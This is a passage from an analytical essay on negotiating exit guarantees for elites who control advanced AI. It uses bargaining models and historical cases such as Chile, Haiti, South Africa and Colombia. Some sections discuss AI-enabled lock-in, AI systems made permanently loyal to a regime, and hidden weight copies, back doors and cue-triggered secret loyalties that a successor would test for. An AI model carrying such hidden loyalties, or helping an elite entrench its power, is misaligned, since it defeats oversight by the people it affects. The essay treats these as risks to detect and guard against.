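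An outside guarantor would find it hardest to restrain a successor that governs the country with the strongest AI. In Walter's examples, the guarantor could overpower the side it had to restrain. Ethiopia was much stronger than Sudan, and Britain was much stronger than Zimbabwe. Perhaps no state could overpower a government whose AI systems ran its army and found weaknesses in other countries' computer networks. Punishing such a government might do the guarantor more harm than it could bear, which would lower q however large the promised penalty was.

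A weaker country could still have influence if it controlled something the successor needed. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The Dutch or Taiwanese government could threaten to stop supplies if the successor broke the guarantee. But existing chips would keep working for years, and a country with much better AI might learn to make its own. The threat would then weaken, as the elite's own threat to return does.

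The guarantor might also depend on the successor. If its hospitals, banks and ministries ran on the successor's AI models, it would hesitate to impose a penalty that could lead the successor to cut off access. A guarantor with its own chips and models would be freer to act. There may be few such states, though, and they would probably be the successor's rivals, who could gain more from a dispute over the old elite than from a settlement.

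## What binding guarantees cost later majorities

Bonds, sealed chips, treaty-following agents and foreign guarantors would all slow the erosion of an exit guarantee. That helps the people it protects, but in several countries such erosion also allowed democracy to become complete. Argentina put its torturers on trial once Congress no longer feared the army. Chile's voters gained the right to elect their whole Senate only when Pinochet's appointed senators were gone. In Fearon and Francois's model, power-sharing is permanent if the old elite's threat to return to power never weakens. If that threat can disappear, power-sharing eventually gives way to full democracy, unless the elite sees this coming and strikes first.

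The worry about guarantees that enforce themselves runs as follows:

1. The terms of an exit reflect who was strong when the two sides signed, so they tend to favour the departing elite.
2. Later majorities have corrected such terms as the elite grew weaker.
3. A guarantee that never weakens would stop them from doing so.
4. By then AI may have taken over the work that once gave citizens leverage, which would leave them no other way to force a new bargain.

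An unjust settlement could therefore outlast everyone who agreed to it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues similarly for this last step, and adds that the owners of AI could turn their wealth into political power. The last step is a forecast, whereas the earlier ones have some historical precedent.

### An eroding guarantee and a permanent one

In the worked example from Fearon and Francois's model, staying in power is worth 6.55 to the elite out of a possible 10. A benefit that arrives next year is worth 0.9 of its full value today, and ρ is the chance that the guarantee lasts another year. The smallest share of yearly income that will persuade the elite to leave is then

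6.55 × (1 − 0.9ρ).

With ρ at 0.97, the share is 0.83. If the guarantee never erodes, ρ is 1 and the share falls to 0.66. These are the best terms citizens could hope for, since an elite that can dictate the offer would ask for a little more.

| Yearly chance that the guarantee lapses | Elite's share until then | Citizens' share at first | Average wait for the change | Citizens' expected share after 50 years |
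|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.95 | 0.05 | 20 years | 0.93 |
| 3 per cent | 0.83 | 0.17 | 33 years | 0.82 |
| 1 per cent | 0.71 | 0.29 | 100 years | 0.57 |
| None | 0.66 | 0.34 | For ever | 0.34 |
| No exit, with a 5 per cent yearly chance of a successful uprising | All of it | 0.04 | 20 years | 0.74 |

All four guarantees are worth a total of 6.55 to the elite and 3.45 to the citizens. But the citizens eventually get everything under an eroding guarantee, and never do under a permanent one.

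The totals match only because the model discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, so that income arriving in fifty years counts for about half of one per cent of its value. That rate may fairly describe how a general or an executive bargains, but it is much harder to defend as a way of weighing the interests of people who aren't born yet. If citizens discounted the future at 2 per cent a year instead, the guarantee with a 3 per cent chance of lapsing would be worth about 33 to them and the permanent one about 17.

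The last row of the table shows that after fifty years, citizens under the permanent guarantee have less than half of what they could have expected with no deal, because the old rulers would probably have fallen by then. In this example, the permanent guarantee leaves citizens worse off than no deal from about the eleventh year onwards, so it benefits the generation that signs it but harms later ones. The guarantee with a 3 per cent chance of lapsing leaves citizens better off on average than no deal in every year.

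Anyone who cares about later generations should prefer the eroding guarantee, but the permanent one has two advantages for citizens. It doubles their share at once, from 0.17 to 0.34, which matters a great deal if they are poor. It also spares them uncertainty, since the guarantee with a 3 per cent chance of lapsing each year has a 40 per cent chance of still being in force after thirty years.

The permanent guarantee also removes the elite's reason to do what Myanmar's generals did and seize power before its protection runs out. Suppose the elite can foresee half of all lapses and tries to retake power each time, with the 0.9025 chance of success from the earlier example. About 45 per cent of lapses would then end in the elite's return instead of democracy. The table therefore overstates how much the eroding guarantees benefit later generations. They are much better than the permanent guarantee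 only if the protection lapses without the elite trying to retake power.

### Paying former slave owners

Haiti's people had freed themselves from slavery and won independence from France by 1804. In 1825 France demanded 150 million francs and trade advantages in return for recognising the new state. The money was partly to compensate plantation owners for losing the people they had enslaved, according to Oosterlinck, Panizza and colleagues (2022) in *A Debt of Dishonor*. Fourteen French gunboats were in Port-au-Prince harbour at the time, according to Cushion's *Neocolonialism through Debt*.

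The sum was at least ten times Haiti's annual revenue, according to *Haiti's independence debt*, a history from the French national library. To pay the first of five instalments, Haiti had to borrow 30 million francs in France, so it owed money to bankers as well as the former colonists. It soon fell behind, and in 1838 France cut the remaining balance to 60 million francs.

The European Correspondent's *Colonial reckoning* reports that Haiti had paid off the indemnity by 1883 but kept repaying related loans until 1952, with debt repayments taking 80 per cent of the state budget in 1900. Actu Alt Plus' *Dette d’Haïti envers la France* (2026) dates the last payment to 1947 and gives the total as 112 million francs. According to The New York Times' *Haiti’s Lost Billions*, Haiti is the only country where the descendants of enslaved people paid their former masters' families for generations.

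Haiti's debt to its former French elite was closer to a ransom than an exit guarantee, because the French had already lost the war. But it shows what can happen when someone outside a country can enforce a payment to its former elite. No Haitian government could cancel the debt by winning an election.

Revision now depends on French voters. On 3 December 2026 the French National Assembly voted 134 to 0, with 49 abstentions, for a bill on reparations for slavery. The bill would create a Franco-Haitian committee to assess what France owes Haiti for the indemnity, according to Le Nouvelliste's *Haïti salue le vote de l’Assemblée nationale française en faveur d’une loi* (2026). HaitiLibre cautions that the bill creates no right to payment and may well fail in the Senate. Even if France eventually pays, the people who bore most of the cost are long dead.

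Britain's payment to slave owners is a closer parallel because it was a bargain with a domestic elite. In 1833 Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire and voted the owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending. The people they had enslaved received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners without pay, as "apprentices", for up to six years.

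Protests in the colonies and a campaign in Britain ended the apprenticeships in 1838, two years early. But the government had borrowed most of the £20 million and did not finish repaying the loan until 2015, as Actu Alt Plus notes. Descendants of enslaved people were among the taxpayers who helped repay it.

No later Parliament could easily have undone Britain's compensation to slave owners. The owners had their money within a few years, and the bonds that financed it passed to investors who had never owned anyone. Defaulting on the bonds would have hurt those investors and made it more expensive for Britain to borrow. A guarantee that a government pays at once with borrowed money is nearly irrevocable, even without new technology.

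But the burden on later British majorities was light, because the sum was fixed and the economy grew many times over. Defenders of the payment can also argue that it ended slavery sooner and without a war. Haiti's debt was also a fixed sum, but Haiti was poor, grew slowly and borrowed on bad terms. A retained share of income, like the 0.66 in the worked example, would not shrink as the country grew richer.

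### Chile's constitution

Pinochet's government wrote Chile's constitution in 1980, and it was still in force when he gave up the presidency ten years later. It provided for nine appointed senators and stopped the president from dismissing the heads of the armed forces. Amending it required a three-fifths vote in both chambers of Congress, or two thirds for the most important chapters.

The electoral system that came with it gave each district two seats, and a coalition won both only if it got twice as many votes as the runner-up. If the centre-left won 60 per cent and the right 35, each took one seat. The right could therefore block constitutional changes with little more than a third of the votes.

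Some ordinary laws had similar protection. The day before Pinochet left office, his government published an education law that Congress could change only by a four-sevenths vote. Congress replaced it in 2009, three years after secondary school students shut down much of the school system in protest.

Chile's constitution changed slowly. The opposition negotiated a first set of amendments in 1989, before the handover of power. In 2005 Congress abolished the appointed senators and let the president dismiss military commanders. By then centre-left presidents had chosen some of these senators, so the right had less to lose. Congress replaced the electoral system in 2015. After mass protests in 2019, 78 per cent of voters asked for a new constitution. Voters then rejected one draft in 2022 and a more conservative one in 2023, so the old text stayed in force with its many amendments.

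Chile removed most of the old elite's privileges without a coup, and voters twice declined to replace the whole constitution. But removing the unelected senators took fifteen years from 1990, and it happened when the people those senators protected no longer needed them.

Like Chile, many countries became democracies under a constitution written by the old regime. Albertus and Menaldo count 39 such cases among 80 transitions to democracy since 1945. Fearon and Francois summarise the pair's 2018 book, *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, as finding that these democracies had more restricted voting rights, more discriminatory policies, greater economic inequality and less redistribution through social spending. Brazil, Peru and Ecuador, for example, kept property or literacy requirements for voting until the 1980s, which excluded many of the people most likely to want the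 settlement changed.

These are associations, and causation may run partly in the other direction. Where wealth is already concentrated, an elite can more easily impose a constitution and later resist taxes, whatever the constitution says. The findings are still evidence against the idea that such guarantees protect only a few retired generals and leave the public no worse off.

### Influence that voters can't see

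Secret files are harder for a majority to oppose than a constitution, which it can at least see and campaign against. Files that protect the old elite by deterring prosecution can also be used to demand favours.

Ang and Nalepa (2019), in *Can Transitional Justice Improve the Quality of Representation in New Democracies?*, argue that former rulers can threaten to expose politicians who once collaborated with them unless those politicians adopt the rulers' preferred policies. The remedy they examine is lustration, which removes the threat by revealing who collaborated. Using data on 84 countries that became democracies after 1946, they find that lustration can make politicians more responsive to voters, depending on how severe it is and how much the politicians have to hide.

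Ang and Nalepa also find that the scope for blackmail grows as the politician's views get closer to those of the old elite, even though a sympathetic politician needs less persuading. Such a politician gives up little by making a small concession, and voters will probably put it down to conviction.

In July 1989, the chief of Poland's secret police ordered agents to use the "materials at their disposal" to make members of parliament vote for a communist president, according to *How Does Kompromat Affect Politics?* (Nalepa and Sonin 2022). In 1996, the interior minister estimated that about a third of the 25,000 retired officers had compromising material. Nalepa and Sonin's model implies that the countries that most need to open their secret police files are the least likely to do so, because politicians are more tempted to leave rivals under suspicion when those rivals are more likely to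 be compromised.

An AI-controlling elite that kept records of what politicians had asked its systems could exert the same kind of pressure. Later majorities would vote for one policy and get another without knowing why, and this harm wouldn't appear in any settlement.

### May one generation bind the next?

Thomas Jefferson thought that one generation had no right to bind the next. In a letter to James Madison of September 1789, he argued that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no authority over it. He calculated from life expectancy tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under nineteen years, and he considered any law or public debt that lasted longer an act of force. He didn't think the power to repeal a law was enough, because factions, bribery and the difficulty of assembling a majority could prevent the repeal of a bad law. Chile's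 education law is a fair example of this.

Madison replied that later generations can fairly inherit part of a debt that paid for something they enjoy, such as the independence the United States had just won. He also warned that if all laws lapsed on a known date, property would lose value as the date approached and rival groups would fight over what came next.

Madison's argument about debts is probably the best defence of an exit guarantee. Citizens who grow up in a democracy because their grandparents bought out a dictatorship have received something valuable. But the argument justifies charging them only up to the value of that benefit. In the worked example, people living fifty years after the exit would have done better with no deal than with the permanent guarantee, so by Madison's reasoning they owe far less than 66 per cent of their income.

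Later writers have mostly argued about whether a constitution resembles the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast. He told his crew to tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and to ignore him if he begged for release. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), the political theorist Stephen Holmes argued that binding rules can give people more power. He reasoned that inherited rules let a majority make decisions, because a generation that had to settle afresh how to vote and who may speak would never get round to governing.

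Jon Elster, who had done much to popularise the comparison with Ulysses, later doubted it. *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) points out that Ulysses bound himself, whereas people who write constitutions usually bind others, often their political opponents or those not yet born. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that later citizens may reject a rule because they have thought about it and reached a different view, not because they are in the grip of passion. He imagines a woman who adopts a strict religious faith, locks up her library of theology and gives a friend the key, with orders never to return it. If she later has honest doubts and asks for the key, it is far from obvious that the friend respects her by refusing.

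An exit guarantee fits Elster's description rather well, since the elite mainly wants to bind the successor and every government after it. Holmes's defence covers some parts of such a settlement, like rules that guarantee the losing side a fair trial or let it compete in elections. It doesn't cover a clause that gives named families two thirds of the national income, because that clause removes a subject from the majority's control without giving the majority any new ability to govern.

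But Waldron's objection can't settle the matter alone, because the religious woman in his example was free before she gave up the key. Citizens under a dictatorship, or under an elite that controls all powerful AI, aren't free to begin with, and may be able to gain some freedom only by promising to leave certain things alone.

### When nothing wears away

All these writers assumed that people would have to maintain any constraint. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that this may stop being true with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. The paper argues that AGI would make lock-in technically possible, meaning that an institution could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years.

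Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could let an institution keep following its founders' goals, for three reasons. First, digital storage can preserve a text or an AI model exactly, because a computer can compare copies and repair errors. Second, if an unforeseen case arises, the institution can consult a preserved AI system that interprets the goals as the founders would have. Third, if AI systems loyal to those goals control enough force, nobody inside or outside the institution can disrupt them. Finnveden and colleagues don't claim that this would be good.

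They list several things that have brought down institutions, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and social or technological change that favours new values. Several of these were present as Chile's amnesty weakened. An AI system trained in 1978 to preserve the amnesty's original meaning would presumably have given the same answer in 2006 as in 1990.

A regime could also keep its supporters loyal more easily. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a regime can never be sure of its human supporters, but might be able to make AI supporters permanently loyal. It adds that advanced AI could let people make binding commitments of indefinite length.

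Besides committing money, an exit settlement would fix the values of whoever negotiated it, probably in a hurry and under threat. Many members of Parliament in 1833 thought it plainly fair to compensate slave owners for lost property and give the enslaved nothing, a view few people would defend now. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that fixing today's values in powerful AI systems could cut off this kind of moral progress.

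Current technology is nowhere near this reliable. As the earlier example of successive AI agents showed, a guarantee could easily fail within twenty years. Such a failure would not necessarily serve the majority the way the gradual weakening of Chile's guarantees did. Human guarantees weakened as power and opinion shifted towards the public, but a technical guarantee fails when someone finds a flaw in it, and that person might just as easily be working for the old elite.

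### If the choice is a firm promise or no exit

Defenders of binding guarantees can reply that the alternative is continued rule by the elite, not a revisable settlement. In the worked example, no share will make the elite leave if its guarantee is likely to lapse too soon, so a more durable guarantee could make an exit possible. People who care about later majorities can hardly prefer continued elite rule, under which those majorities would never get to vote.

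The strength of this reply depends on whether the elite's rule would have ended without a deal. With a 5 per cent yearly chance of an uprising, it eventually would have, so a permanent deal leaves later generations worse off. The reply is much stronger if AI systems guard the elite so well that no uprising can ever succeed, because citizens would then get nothing for ever without a deal, and almost any share would be an improvement.

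But citizens would also get their worst terms then. If the chance of a successful uprising fell from 5 per cent a year to 1 per cent, even a permanent guarantee would have to leave the elite 91 per cent of the income. If uprisings became impossible and an exit raised the country's income by a tenth, the elite would want all of the original income, and citizens would receive at most the extra tenth. A permanent settlement signed after citizens had lost their leverage would hold them to such terms indefinitely, so the case for bargaining early is stronger for permanent guarantees than for ones that fade.

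Another reply is that a firm promise can be smaller. When the elite expects the guarantee to erode, it asks for 0.83, partly to compensate for that risk. Removing the risk saves the public 0.17 of its income each year, at least at first. The promise can also be narrower. A guarantee that nobody will imprison a former executive denies later majorities some justice but takes little of their money, and it ends when the executive dies. A guaranteed share in an AI company can pass to heirs and has no natural end. Negotiators who can make only a few promises unbreakable would do less harm by choosing ones that expire with the people they protect.

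### Safe landings and the next seizure of power

Later majorities might also face more people who try to take power because they know they can retire safely. Suppose an executive has a 50 per cent chance of seizing control of the leading AI systems, and the effort and risk of trying count as a loss of 3. Success leads, some years later, to a retirement worth 7 if the exit guarantee holds and to prison, worth 0, if it doesn't.

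If the guarantee is certain to hold, the attempt is worth 3.5, which is more than it costs, even if the executive gets no benefit from ruling. If the guarantee has only an even chance of holding, the attempt is worth 1.75 and the executive stays at work. An unreliable guarantee therefore deters some seizures that a reliable one would encourage. The trials in Argentina may have deterred coups in other countries in this way, though nobody can count how many.

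Larcom, Sarr and Willems (2013), in *What shall we do with the bad dictator?*, analyse the related problem of what happens when the world becomes more committed to punishing brutal rulers. In their model, potential dictators first decide whether to seek power, which requires some sacrifice. Those who succeed choose how many atrocities to commit in each of two periods. Between the periods, other countries can offer the ruler an amnesty in return for leaving. These countries lose credibility if they offer amnesty after promising punishment, so they do it only when they expect the ruler's future atrocities to be worse than that loss.

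In the model, a stronger commitment to punish leads fewer cruel people to seek power, and some of those who still do commit fewer atrocities. By the same reasoning, a reliable guarantee of safe exit would lead more cruel people to seek power, as in the example of the executive.

But tougher punishment mostly deters the milder candidates, so the cruel rulers who remain are worse on average. It also gives some rulers a reason to commit extra atrocities to force an amnesty.

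Suppose other countries will offer an amnesty once they expect a ruler to commit at least 5 units of atrocities in the next period. A ruler who would otherwise commit 4 can pretend to be worse by committing 6. Other countries know that some rulers do this. If the rulers who would naturally commit between 4 and 6 are evenly spread over that range and all commit 6, other countries expect an average of 5 from them in the next period, so they offer the amnesty. The more credibility other countries would lose by offering an amnesty, the worse a ruler has to behave to get one. Larcom and colleagues conclude that tougher punishment could increase or reduce atrocities overall.

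Their main example is Joseph Kony, the leader of a Ugandan rebel group. The International Criminal Court indicted him in 2005. In 2008 he refused to sign a peace agreement unless the court dropped the charges, and his forces then killed at least 800 people in three weeks. This fits the model, but Uganda and its neighbours had attacked his camps just before the killings began, and those attacks could explain the killings equally well.

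The model concerns atrocities, so applying it to AI requires some care. Its most useful lesson is probably that if governments prosecute or regulate people who have a little dangerous control over AI, but offer a generous exit to those who have too much to confront, anyone near the dividing line has a reason to acquire more. A company could build hidden data centres or make a ministry dependent on its systems so that the government would offer it an exit.

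Governments would therefore like to announce in advance that they will never make such a deal, and then make one if an elite takes control anyway. This is time inconsistency again, but this time the public is tempted to break its word. Refusing to discuss exit guarantees wouldn't solve the problem, because an ambitious executive can work out that a frightened government will negotiate. The problem is milder when control came from lawful business success, since a guarantee then doesn't reward a crime. It could still reward winning the race to build the most powerful systems, and so intensify that race.

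## Guarantees that can be revised

An elite won't leave in return for a guarantee that the next parliament can cancel, but a guarantee that no parliament can change may harm people who had no say in it. Between these extremes, negotiators can make only the least harmful promises irrevocable, set an end date, let the successor buy its way out, or protect only those who disclose what they have kept. They can also agree on how later majorities may amend the settlement.

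### Which promises to make firm

A promise not to kill or torture a retired executive barely limits later majorities, who can still tax, legislate and rewrite the constitution. A promise of a fair trial even leaves them free to prosecute. The settlement could require judges whom the government can't replace, bar charges under laws passed after the alleged crime, and cap the sentence. Under such a promise, Senegal's new majority could have prosecuted the killings of protesters without first fighting over an amnesty.

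A capped income can also be cheap to provide. Suppose fifty former rulers of a country of 50 million people each receive a thousand times the average income. Together they take 0.1 per cent of total income, and the cap rises with the average. The elite in Fearon and Francois's model would refuse this because it values income in proportion to the amount. But someone with a thousand times the average income would gain little comfort from having a million times. The cap might satisfy people who mainly want comfort and safety, though it won't satisfy those who want to shape the future with the AI systems they built. Nobody knows which description better fits the elites who control AI.

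Vetoes, control of AI systems and secrecy are much more dangerous to make permanent. A veto can block every other revision, including its own repeal. Control of AI systems preserves the threat that the former elite will return to power. Secrecy stops voters from learning what they might want to change, and would also conceal any copy of the model weights that the elite had kept.

Narrow promises may also last longer. Courts have less reason to overturn amnesties that exclude international crimes, and Mallinder cites research suggesting that such amnesties may do better at ending wars. According to United Nations guidance quoted by Mallinder, UN mediators may not endorse amnesties for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity or gross human rights violations, but amnesties for offences such as rebellion are often encouraged. In Mallinder's data, 22 per cent of amnesties cover international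 crimes and 23 per cent explicitly exclude them.

The elite loses the tools it could have used to defend its guarantee, so it would need a bond or an outside guarantor instead. Either side could still cheat. Former rulers could get around an income cap by sending money to relatives and foundations, and a hostile government could search old tax returns for something to charge them with. The safety promise should also be limited to acts committed before the exit, or it would permit new crimes.

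### Expiry dates

In the worked example, the elite will leave only for a package worth at least 6.55, and a benefit that arrives next year is worth 0.9 of its full value today. A share α that lasts n years is worth

10α × (1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>).

If nobody can break the guarantee early, a larger share can therefore end sooner:

| Elite's share | Years it must last | Citizens' share until then | Value to citizens who discount at 2 per cent a year |
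|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | For ever | 0.34 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.3 | 35 |
| 0.8 | 17 | 0.2 | 38 |
| All of it | 11 | Nothing | 40 |

Patient citizens value every package with an end date at least twice as much as the permanent one, and more than the eroding guarantee from the previous section, which was worth 33 to them. The people who live through the early years lose out. With a share of 0.8, citizens receive 0.2 a year until the seventeenth year. Without a deal, they could have expected more than that from about the sixth year, because by then there would have been roughly a one in four chance that an uprising had succeeded and given them 0.8 a year.

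In the last row, the elite keeps everything for eleven years, so it has only promised to leave later. Citizens would need some way to hold it to that promise.

The elite's temptation to retake power grows as the guarantee nears its end. In the original example, the elite keeps 95 per cent of its strength, and an attempt to retake power is worth 6.22. Three years into a 17-year guarantee, the remaining payments are worth 6.17, so the elite would do better to try. If it kept half its strength, it would wait until about five years before the end. If it kept only a twentieth, an attempt would be worth 0.33, less than one year's payment of 0.8. An end date therefore works best after a thorough handover. Even then, the elite should have something to lose after the last payment, such as a promise of personal safety that lapses if it tries to return.

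The successor's temptation shrinks over the same period, because less is left to seize. With five years to go, the remaining payments are worth 3.28, about half their original value. If the country's income isn't growing quickly, a bond that was large enough at the start stays large enough.

South Africa used end dates in its transition from apartheid. The National Party, which had governed since 1948, wanted permanent power-sharing but settled for five years. Under the interim constitution of 1993, any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim a proportionate number of cabinet posts until 1999. Albertus and Menaldo add that a sunset clause protected soldiers, police officers and civil servants from replacement. The National Party won about a fifth of the vote in 1994, and its leader, F. W. de Klerk, became a deputy president. The party left the government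 in 1996, after the permanent constitution omitted power-sharing.

The cabinet seats ended without a coup, but the old elite could give them up more easily than any other part of the settlement. Albertus and Menaldo quote an assessment that much the same people still owned the main industries, led the civil service and sat in the judiciary. The constitution protected property separately, with no end date. Negotiators for an AI settlement should therefore check which benefits expire. If the elite's board seats lapse after five years but its shares don't, the company can spend those five years financing parties that promise to renew the seats.

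### Revision at a price

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a 1972 article by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, distinguishes three ways of protecting a right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they can take it without the holder's consent if they pay a price that someone else sets. The law can also make a right inalienable, so that even a willing holder can't sell it.

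Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town that would pay $10 million to turn a tract of land into a park. A thousand people own the land, and each values their plot at $8,000, so a sale could benefit everyone. But if enough owners hold out for more than $10,000, there will be no park. A liability rule prevents this by letting the town buy at $8,000. An exit settlement would have the same holdout problem if each of its fifty beneficiaries had to consent to any change.

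The elite's shares and data centres suit a liability rule. The elite would receive an official price for them but could not refuse a sale, and it would lose anything the assets were worth to it beyond that price. Personal safety should be inalienable. Otherwise a rich government could buy the right to imprison its predecessors, or pressure a retired executive into selling their protection from imprisonment.

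Much then depends on the buyout price. Suppose the settlement lets the successor buy out the elite's permanent share, worth 6.55, for a fixed sum of 7. If the share's value grows by 30 per cent a year, the share will be worth more than that within a year. After ten years it will be worth 90, and the successor will still be able to buy it for 7. An elite that expected rapid growth would therefore see little difference between this guarantee and one that expired almost immediately.

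Arbitrators could instead value the share at the time of purchase, but they would have to forecast income. The share is worth 6.55 times the current year's income if income stays constant, and 11.9 times if income grows by 5 per cent a year for ever. Former rulers would therefore hire experts to predict rapid growth, while the government's experts would predict stagnation.

In South Africa, the price the state must pay for property it takes is contested. The 1996 constitution lets the state take property for a public purpose or in the public interest if it pays "just and equitable" compensation, which takes account of the market value and how the owner acquired the property. A law that President Cyril Ramaphosa signed in January 2025 describes cases in which the fair amount may be nothing. A later majority thus read the clause differently from white landowners who had taken it as a promise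 of roughly the market price.

The successor could also regulate a company heavily to depress its price before buying it. Basing the price on the company's average value over several earlier years would make this harder. Another method is to let owners name their own price and tax them on it, as the economist Arnold Harberger proposed for property taxes in the 1960s. At a tax of 2 per cent, an owner who declares 200 for something worth 100 pays 4 a year instead of 2, while one who declares 50 risks having to sell it for 50. Harberger's method works less well if the successor urgently needs to buy a dangerous data centre, because the elite could name an enormous price and pay the tax for a year or two.

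Paying the full price helps citizens only if they can borrow at a low interest rate. To buy out the permanent share, the successor must raise 6.55 times its yearly income. If it borrows at 10 per cent, the yearly interest is about 0.66 times its income, the same as it used to pay the elite. At 2 per cent the interest is only 0.13 times its income, and if the government kept paying 0.66, it would clear the debt in about twelve years. Citizens gain because they are more patient than the elite. But a new government may not find anyone willing to lend so much at 2 per cent, and the debt would bind later taxpayers much as the loan for Britain's slave owners did.

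### Protection in return for disclosure

South Africa also offered amnesty person by person. Its Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which began work in 1995, had a committee that could free applicants from prosecution and civil claims. An applicant had to show that the act had a political objective and disclose everything relevant about it, but didn't have to apologise. By November 2000 the committee had granted 849 of 7,112 applications and refused 5,392, and later decisions brought the total granted to a little over 1,100.

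The low success rate is weak evidence of how strictly the committee judged disclosure, because many applicants were prisoners whose crimes had nothing to do with politics. The refusals in well-known cases are more informative. In 1999 the committee didn't believe the account given by police officers involved in the death of the activist Steve Biko, and it turned down their applications.

The offer worked only on people who feared a trial. In August 1996 a court convicted Eugene de Kock, who had commanded a police death squad, and former colleagues hurried to apply for amnesty. That October another court acquitted Magnus Malan, a former defence minister, and very few soldiers came forward. The police and the army differed in other ways, but the contrast is what one would expect if fear of trial drove applications. The commission later gave prosecutors about 300 names, and few of them stood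 trial. Perpetrators who had kept quiet mostly did as well as those who confessed, and in 2025 Ramaphosa set up an inquiry into whether politicians had blocked the prosecutions.

Colombia built a sharper set of incentives into its 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas. The agreement created the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a court known by its Spanish initials, JEP, for the gravest crimes of rebels and soldiers alike. *Colonel Mejía’s conviction and the countdown for transitional justice* describes its scale of penalties:

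| What the defendant does | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Admits responsibility at the start, tells the truth and makes amends | 5 to 8 years of restricted liberty outside prison |
| Does the same, but late | 5 to 8 years in prison |
| Denies responsibility and loses at trial | 15 to 20 years in prison |

The JEP passed its first sentences in September 2025. On the 16th it gave seven former FARC leaders the maximum of eight years outside prison for more than 21,000 kidnappings, by the count in International IDEA's *Special Jurisdiction for Peace delivers its first two rulings* (2025). JEP (2025) stated that 92 per cent of such kidnappings had previously gone unpunished. On the 18th it sentenced twelve former soldiers to between five and a half and eight years over 135 killings of civilians whom the army had passed off as guerrillas. *Colombia* (2025), an analysis of the two judgments, explains that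 all nineteen keep the lighter penalty only if they work on projects for victims, go on telling the truth and commit no new crimes.

Colonel Hernán Mejía had commanded the twelve soldiers' battalion but denied his role. In December 2025 the court sentenced him to 20 years in prison for 72 killings, partly on the evidence of former subordinates. About nine in ten of the people the court has indicted have admitted responsibility. If a defendant considers every year of punishment equally bad, denial makes sense only when the chance of conviction is below 40 per cent, because a 40 per cent chance of 20 years averages 8 years, the same as the punishment for admitting responsibility.

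Conditional guarantees also give the authorities power over the people who depend on them. The court released Mejía from prison when he accepted its authority, then ordered his arrest in May 2023 after he attacked the peace agreement and the victims in speeches and online, as Cesar Noticias reported. The victims had good reason to be angry, but a condition that restricts what a former ruler says about a settlement could easily be used to silence opposition to it.

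A successor can also make the conditions impossible to meet by not funding them. The sentences require projects such as finding missing people and educating communities about landmines. The first two judgments became final only in July 2026, according to El Espectador's *La JEP deja en firme sus dos primeras sentencias de secuestros* (2026), and the FARC leaders began serving theirs that September, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué la JEP se tomó 9 años para sancionar a “Timochenko* (2026). By then Colombia's president was Abelardo de la Espriella, who had opposed the court. ICTJ's *Complying with JEP Rulings Is an Obligation of the Colombian State* (2026) cites an official estimate that the first sanctions could cost up to 500 billion pesos, and notes that two governments will have to keep paying. An exit settlement should therefore say that a former ruler doesn't lose protection for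 failing to do something the government never funded.

Many victims may want harsher punishment. *Colombia* describes two surveys, five years apart, in which more people valued prison for a killer than valued house arrest combined with clearing landmines.

### Disclosing back doors and copies

For an AI-controlling elite, the most useful disclosures would concern its remaining power rather than its past crimes:

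| What the elite must disclose | What the disclosure should contain | How the successor can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | Where each copy went and who could use it | Compare storage and network records, and trace chips that could run a copy |
| Hidden access | Every unrecorded account, key and back door, with a demonstration | Close it, then check that it no longer works |
| Secret loyalties in the AI systems | The cue, and the training data that produced the behaviour | Run the system with and without the cue |

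These tests can show that a disclosure is true but not that it is complete, so full disclosure depends on the elite fearing that somebody will find what it leaves out. In the example from the start, a safe retirement was worth 7 to the departing president and prison 0. If keeping a secret copy is worth an extra 2, successful concealment is worth 9, so attempting it pays only when the chance of discovery is below 2/9, or about 22 per cent. If five people know about the copy and each has a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance of discovery is 41 per cent. If only two know, it is 19 per cent, and keeping the copy pays.

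South Africa's arrangement doesn't fully apply here, because a policeman who confessed to an old murder gave up no power by doing so, whereas an executive who reveals a back door immediately loses the power it provided. The elite would want the successor's bond in place before revealing anything, and might disclose its secrets in stages as the successor met its own obligations.

A middle penalty like Colombia's would be useful here. If the elite lost all its protection for any concealment, someone who had hidden a copy in the first month would have nothing to gain by admitting it in the third year. A reduced pension or a short prison sentence would give that person a reason to come forward while the copy was still dangerous.

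The successor might plant a copy on an executive's computer and claim to have found it. Engineers also make backups and forget them. The penalty should therefore require proof, before judges the government doesn't control, that the person knew about the copy. This lowers the chance of punishing real concealment, so the parties would have to decide whether they feared that more than punishing an innocent person.

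### Amending the settlement

End dates, prices and conditions won't cover every change, so the settlement also needs an amendment procedure. The most familiar is a supermajority rule, which can protect the former elite from a narrow hostile majority. But if the elite controls enough seats to block changes, it gives up nothing. Myanmar's constitution required a three-quarters vote, so the army could block amendments with its reserved seats. Fearon and Francois report that the governing party proposed 114 amendments in January 2020 to reduce the army's role, and the army's members defeated them all.

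However, the procedure didn't keep the dispute inside parliament. Ko Ni, the lawyer who devised Aung San Suu Kyi's new post above the president, then promoted a referendum on an entirely new constitution. A gunman killed him in January 2017. A majority that can't meet the formal requirements looks for a way around them, and the other side may respond with force.

If a guarantee can be revised only by repeated votes, its opponents need patience rather than near-unanimity. Sweden's parliament, for example, normally amends the constitution by passing the same text twice by simple majority, with an election in between. Suppose elections come every four years, and each new parliament independently has a 30 per cent chance of a majority hostile to a former elite because of temporary anger.

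| Votes needed, each in a new parliament | Chance that passing anger ends the guarantee within ten parliaments | Least time a lasting majority needs |
|---|---|---|
| One | 97 per cent | One vote |
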